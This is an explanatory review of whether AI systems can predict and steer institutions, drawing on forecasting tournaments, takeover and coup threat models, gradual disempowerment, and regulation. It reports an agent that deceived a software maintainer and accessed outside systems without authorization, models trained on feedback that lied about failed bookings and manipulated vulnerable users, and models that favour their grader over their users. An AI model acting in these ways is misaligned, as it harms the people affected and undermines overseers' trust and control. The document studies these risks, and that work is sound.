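If regulators sue only companies that profit from steering their rivals with a pricing model, the lawsuits can't show how often such attempts succeed. Suppose 1,000 companies try, 100 profit, and regulators sue one in twenty of those 100. The public hears of five attempts, all successful, although 90% of attempts failed. If only 100 companies had tried and all had profited, the public would still have heard of five successful attempts.

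Other ways of discovering cases favour other kinds of case. People often notice an attempt to deceive them because it is clumsy, so failures like Mythos 5's may be easier to find than successes. If the maintainer had accepted the code, AISI's monitoring might still have caught the agent, but an ordinary company without such monitoring might never have found out. Leaks reveal plans and sales material more readily than results.

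AISI counted attempts as well as incidents, so a rate can be calculated. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21 percent of its 43 runs. With so few runs, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. This range assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not entirely, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The rate also applies to a very hard exercise, always with the usual filters off and sometimes with faulty instructions.

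Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search, a scan of roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from tests and training. The scan did not cover AISI's runs. It found four incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million records, and no others of similar or greater severity. In most of the records, the model had no internet access or no reason to attack anyone, so the rate is little evidence of what an agent would do if it had a hard task and a stranger was in its way.

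## From prediction to manipulation and power

Claude Mythos 5 was willing to deceive a software maintainer, but the maintainer refused its code. Some researchers fear that AI systems will one day do such things successfully, and to whole institutions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Prediction: an AI system predicts an institution's responses better than the institution's own members and its rivals can.
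2. Search: the system can cheaply try many inputs on its model of the institution.
3. Goal: the system, or whoever directs it, has a goal that steering the institution would serve.
4. Slow adaptation: the institution does not notice the steering, or does not adapt in time.

If all four hold, the steerer can keep getting the responses it wants and use what it gains from one institution to influence the next. For example, a firm that steers its regulator into relaxing a rule has more money to spend on the legislature.

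The prediction premise is stronger than necessary, since even a crude model of an institution may correctly rank the inputs that could be used to steer it. The slow adaptation premise should also cover institutions that notice the steering but have no reason to object, like the stores that earned more by following Amazon's price increases.

### AI systems that pursue their own goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would make an AI system very powerful if it were far better at them than people are. One is social manipulation, which includes modelling people and persuading them. Bostrom suggests that a system could use this ability to recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade states and organizations to adopt a course of action. Another is strategizing, which includes overcoming intelligent opponents and forecasting.

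Bostrom supports the goal premise by arguing that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any aim. A system built to prove theorems could seek more computers, and so could one built to cure a disease. But in this part of the book he works out what a system could do if it had the relevant abilities, and he gives little evidence about how predictable institutions are, which the prediction premise depends on.

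Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, breaks the argument into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The paper considers systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and have "strategic awareness", meaning that their models represent the effects of gaining power over people fairly accurately. Strategic awareness therefore includes some ability to make interventional predictions about institutions. The table gives Carlsmith's original estimates of the probability that each step happens by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

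| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

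Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 percent, and doubling any one of them would double the result. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Slow adaptation matters most at the fifth step, because people who notice smaller failures may correct them before they grow.

Carlsmith's argument depends much less on how well AI can predict institutions than Bostrom's account of social manipulation does, because a system could also gain power by hacking computers or inventing weapons. If institutions turned out to be very hard to steer, the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument would become less likely, but the argument would not fail.

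### People who use AI to seize power

The goal premise is easy to satisfy when the goal is a person's, because many people have wanted to rule a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

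AI workers and soldiers could remove that check. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. And a few people at an AI company or in a government could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design.

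Predicting institutions matters most in the last case. An officer's decision to join a coup depends heavily on whether other officers seem likely to join, so a plotter who could predict their decisions would know whom to approach. If the legislature, the courts and rival agencies had equally good systems, they could predict the plotter's actions too. The report therefore recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several bodies, auditing for secret loyalties, and setting clear rules on how organizations may use AI.

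A coup by people might also make a takeover by AI more likely. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have given them an ideal opportunity to take power themselves.

### Losing influence without a takeover

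In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century.

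As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies lose a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens. Competition drives the replacement, because a firm or army that insists on using people may lose to one that uses AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not notice and stop this, because the companies that profit from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. People could also become richer while losing influence, which would make the loss harder to see.

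Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government with advanced AI might foresee unrest and suppress it before it puts pressure on anyone. Even a weak model might be enough. Suppose one in every 1,000 gatherings would turn into serious unrest, and a model flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged gatherings would have led to serious unrest. The model would be nearly useless to a government that wanted to avoid false alarms, but a government willing to ban every flagged gathering could prevent most of the unrest.

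The comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway's experience does not show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that such accounts assume, sometimes implicitly, that AI will improve without interruption. A long pause would give institutions more time to adapt.

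The table shows how much each threat depends on the four premises.

| Threat | Prediction | Search | Whose goal | Slow adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social manipulation by an AI | Essential | Helpful | The AI's | Essential |
| Power-seeking by any means | Helpful | Helpful | The AI's | Essential |
| Coup using AI | Helpful | Helpful | A person's or small group's | Essential |
| Gradual disempowerment | Helpful | Not needed | Ordinary goals, such as profit | Essential |

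Evidence that AI forecasts badly would therefore weaken the fear of social manipulation far more than the fear of gradual disempowerment, but all four fears would be weaker if institutions were shown to adapt quickly.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but remained tools. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

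Some writers distinguish intelligence from power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools and more knowledge. If AI is another such tool, it also makes its users more capable, and an AI system would have to outdo people who use AI rather than people working without it.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that skilled people may already be close to that limit.

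*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that AI will spread slowly, which would give institutions time to adapt. According to a summary on Mihail Velikov's website, the paper gives the example of electrification, which took 40 years to raise productivity because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

This argument is stronger for the whole economy than for a single actor trying to steer an institution. A lobbyist can start using a new model the day it comes out, while the agency being lobbied may need months to approve, buy and test it. The agency's slow adoption would then help the lobbyist. But an agency can also defend itself without AI, for example by asking for more evidence or checking an applicant's claims.

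### What the forecasting tournaments found

Results soon cast doubt on the prediction about forecasting. In 2025 the forecasting website Metaculus entered a bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bot came 37th of 551 in the summer and 23rd of 539 in the fall. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Cup, which no AI had won before.

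A win in the Cup does not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people enter individually rather than as teams and luck affects who finishes first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, still concluded that AI was now close to top human performance, after denying it a year earlier.

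Metaculus has also run a closer test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
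| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that, if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Choosing good bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

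The LessWrong reply *AI is not normal technology* argues that events are proving Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about forecasting and persuasion. The team results do not yet prove them wrong about forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not pull clearly ahead of trained people, and so far it hasn't. But we would expect a tie whether forecasters have reached a ceiling or AI is about to overtake people. The one-point change in the score between spring and summer doesn't settle which is true, because chance could easily explain it. If the bots are several points ahead in 2027, the idea of a ceiling near human performance will be hard to defend.

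ForecastBench, a benchmark from Philip Tetlock's research organization, has similar results. It compares AI with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people with exceptional forecasting records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50 percent would score 50. A forecaster who gave a 68.9 percent chance to everything that happened and a 31.1 percent chance to everything that did not would score 68.9.

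The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new ones. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same season.

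Someone trying to steer an institution may care more about the cost of a forecast than about a small difference in accuracy. De Neufville estimates that an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. One agent read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. An organization that can't afford a team of superforecasters can now get a good forecast for each of its many plans.

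### Why good forecasts may not be enough

These tournaments measure passive forecasts. De Neufville points out that a decision-maker who receives a single probability also needs to know what would make the event more or less likely.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes two tasks that are harder than ordinary forecasting. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if some other event occurs, such as a change of government, while a causal forecast estimates the difference that event makes. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They were preparing a better test.

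Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone trying to steer events. In Alexander's example, a forecaster wants to know whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election, and the Democrats win 80 percent of the time if it is bad and 40 percent of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 60 percent of the time and a good one turns bad 20 percent of the time.

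The forecaster should then expect a bad economy 47 percent of the time after a Democratic win and 30 percent of the time after a Republican one. The election has no effect on the economy in this example. The 17-point difference arises because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and also tends to continue.

The forecaster can solve this by making separate forecasts for each starting point. If the economy starts out bad, the chance that it stays bad is 60 percent whoever wins, so the false effect disappears. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but not for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, such as a private promise between two committee members.

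The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization, to test causal forecasts. As in the artificial societies, researchers can change one thing in a saved game and replay it. These tests can show whether AI systems confuse causes with coincidences, but not how well they understand a real regulator.

Good forecasters can also do badly when events have no close precedent. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. De Neufville thinks a great strength of AI forecasters is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. A steerer who invents a new kind of request has no such record to rely on.

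*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested LLMs on events that happened after their training data ended and found that the models' accuracy depended heavily on the subject and wording of the question. Giving the models news articles improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, partly because they gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. The models were older than those that won in 2026, but an institution could mislead a forecaster with this weakness by planting rumours.

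Someone who can test an institution easily and often may not need superior forecasts to steer it. The FTC says Amazon tested other stores this way with Project Nessie. A tie in a forecasting tournament is therefore weak evidence that such an institution is safe from being steered.

There is less evidence on the other half of the prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. The large persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions, which people can change without risking anything. An official who bends a rule risks losing their job, so a chatbot that moves survey answers by ten points might still fail to persuade an official to bend one.

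### Training that produces steering

The premise that the system aims to steer institutions needs no further evidence when a person directs it to do so. Otherwise, the premise depends on whether training can produce that aim without anyone asking for it.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike warned that a recommendation system rewarded for predicting clicks might learn to change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. A designer can try to prevent this by rewarding the system only for its immediate accuracy, so that it gains nothing from making later clicks easier to predict.

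The researchers tested this with a simple game in which accepting a loss in one round brought a larger reward in the next. A program that maximizes only its immediate reward should never accept the loss. But when the researchers trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger, the surviving programs often learned to accept it. This replacement favored programs that benefited from their earlier choices, even though each program's own learning rule didn't take those benefits into account. The same thing happens to the sales forecaster whose trainer keeps whichever forecasts earn the most after people react.

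Krueger and his co-authors then simulated a recommendation service and found that this kind of training could also make the programs change their users more. Moving the programs between groups of users during training reduced the problem, because a program no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. A company could not easily do this with a system that works for a single client.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found behaviour that looked more deliberate in a 2024 study of LLMs trained on user feedback. Another LLM simulated the users, who rated the model's replies in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The trained model learned to manipulate and deceive them for better ratings. For example, it told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

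Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognize them and manipulate only them. A test on average users would probably have missed this. Similarly, if one official out of fifty at an agency approves almost anything that mentions a deadline, an agent that learns from the agency's decisions could learn to target that official. Using another LLM to filter out bad replies during training helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. The experiment did not test whether the manipulation works on real people, who might complain or stop using the service.

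More recent research concerns the people and programs that grade a model during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

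*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why such habits spread. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every puzzle, unlike a trick that solves only one. The companies want varied training because it makes models more generally useful, so they may find this habit hard to avoid.

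A model that seeks its grader's approval has a reason to predict the grader, and perhaps to influence it. The institution it is most likely to steer without being asked is therefore the company that trains it. For example, it might learn which kinds of report its reviewers rarely check. This is far less ambitious than what Bostrom and Carlsmith describe. A model that wants high marks may have no reason to influence a government or a central bank unless doing so would raise its marks, and Højmark and colleagues did not test for that.

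### Company thresholds and the European ban

Google DeepMind has one of the few company policies that deal directly with manipulation. Its Frontier Safety Framework describes levels of ability at which the company must consider extra precautions before releasing a model. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, over the course of interactions with the model, and so cause severe harm on a large scale.

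The company tests for this with experiments on people. In research published in March 2026, more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, money or health with an AI model. The company measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much the participants' beliefs and choices changed. The frequency of the tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked, so a company can't judge the danger just by counting them.

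These tests involve individuals who know little about the model's purpose and have no colleagues to consult. None measures whether a model can get a committee to approve a request. The definition also refers to interactions with the model, so it fits a chatbot that talks to an official better than it fits a lobbyist who uses a model to search privately through a thousand drafts of a letter before sending one.

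Companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs in such policies. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, and chose to deal with it through rules on how customers may use its products.

The European Union has gone further and banned some manipulation by law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold:

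- The technique significantly impairs the ability of a person or group to make an informed decision, and so materially distorts their behaviour.
- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot escape it by showing that nobody asked the system to manipulate people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

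The law protects people rather than organizations, but it can cover some steering of an organization. If an AI system feeds false safety data to a five-member committee, the members count as a group of persons, and people injured by an unsafe project count as others who suffer harm. The case would be difficult to prove, because it would require showing that the committee would have decided differently without the false data.

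Much of the steering at issue here falls outside the ban. An applicant who uses a model to choose the most effective true facts deceives nobody. A store that raises a price to see whether a rival's software matches it may never influence a decision made by a person at the rival company. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to a general staff that models an enemy command.

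The EU's voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering institutions. It lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that companies should assess, and names "high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets along with large populations. A company that follows the code could therefore test its models on people who act as regulators or judges. But the code also defines the risk in terms of persuasion, deception and personalized targeting, and does not mention a system that steers an institution by learning its procedures. The laws most likely to apply to such a system are those on lobbying, competition or market abuse, and each covers only one kind of institution.
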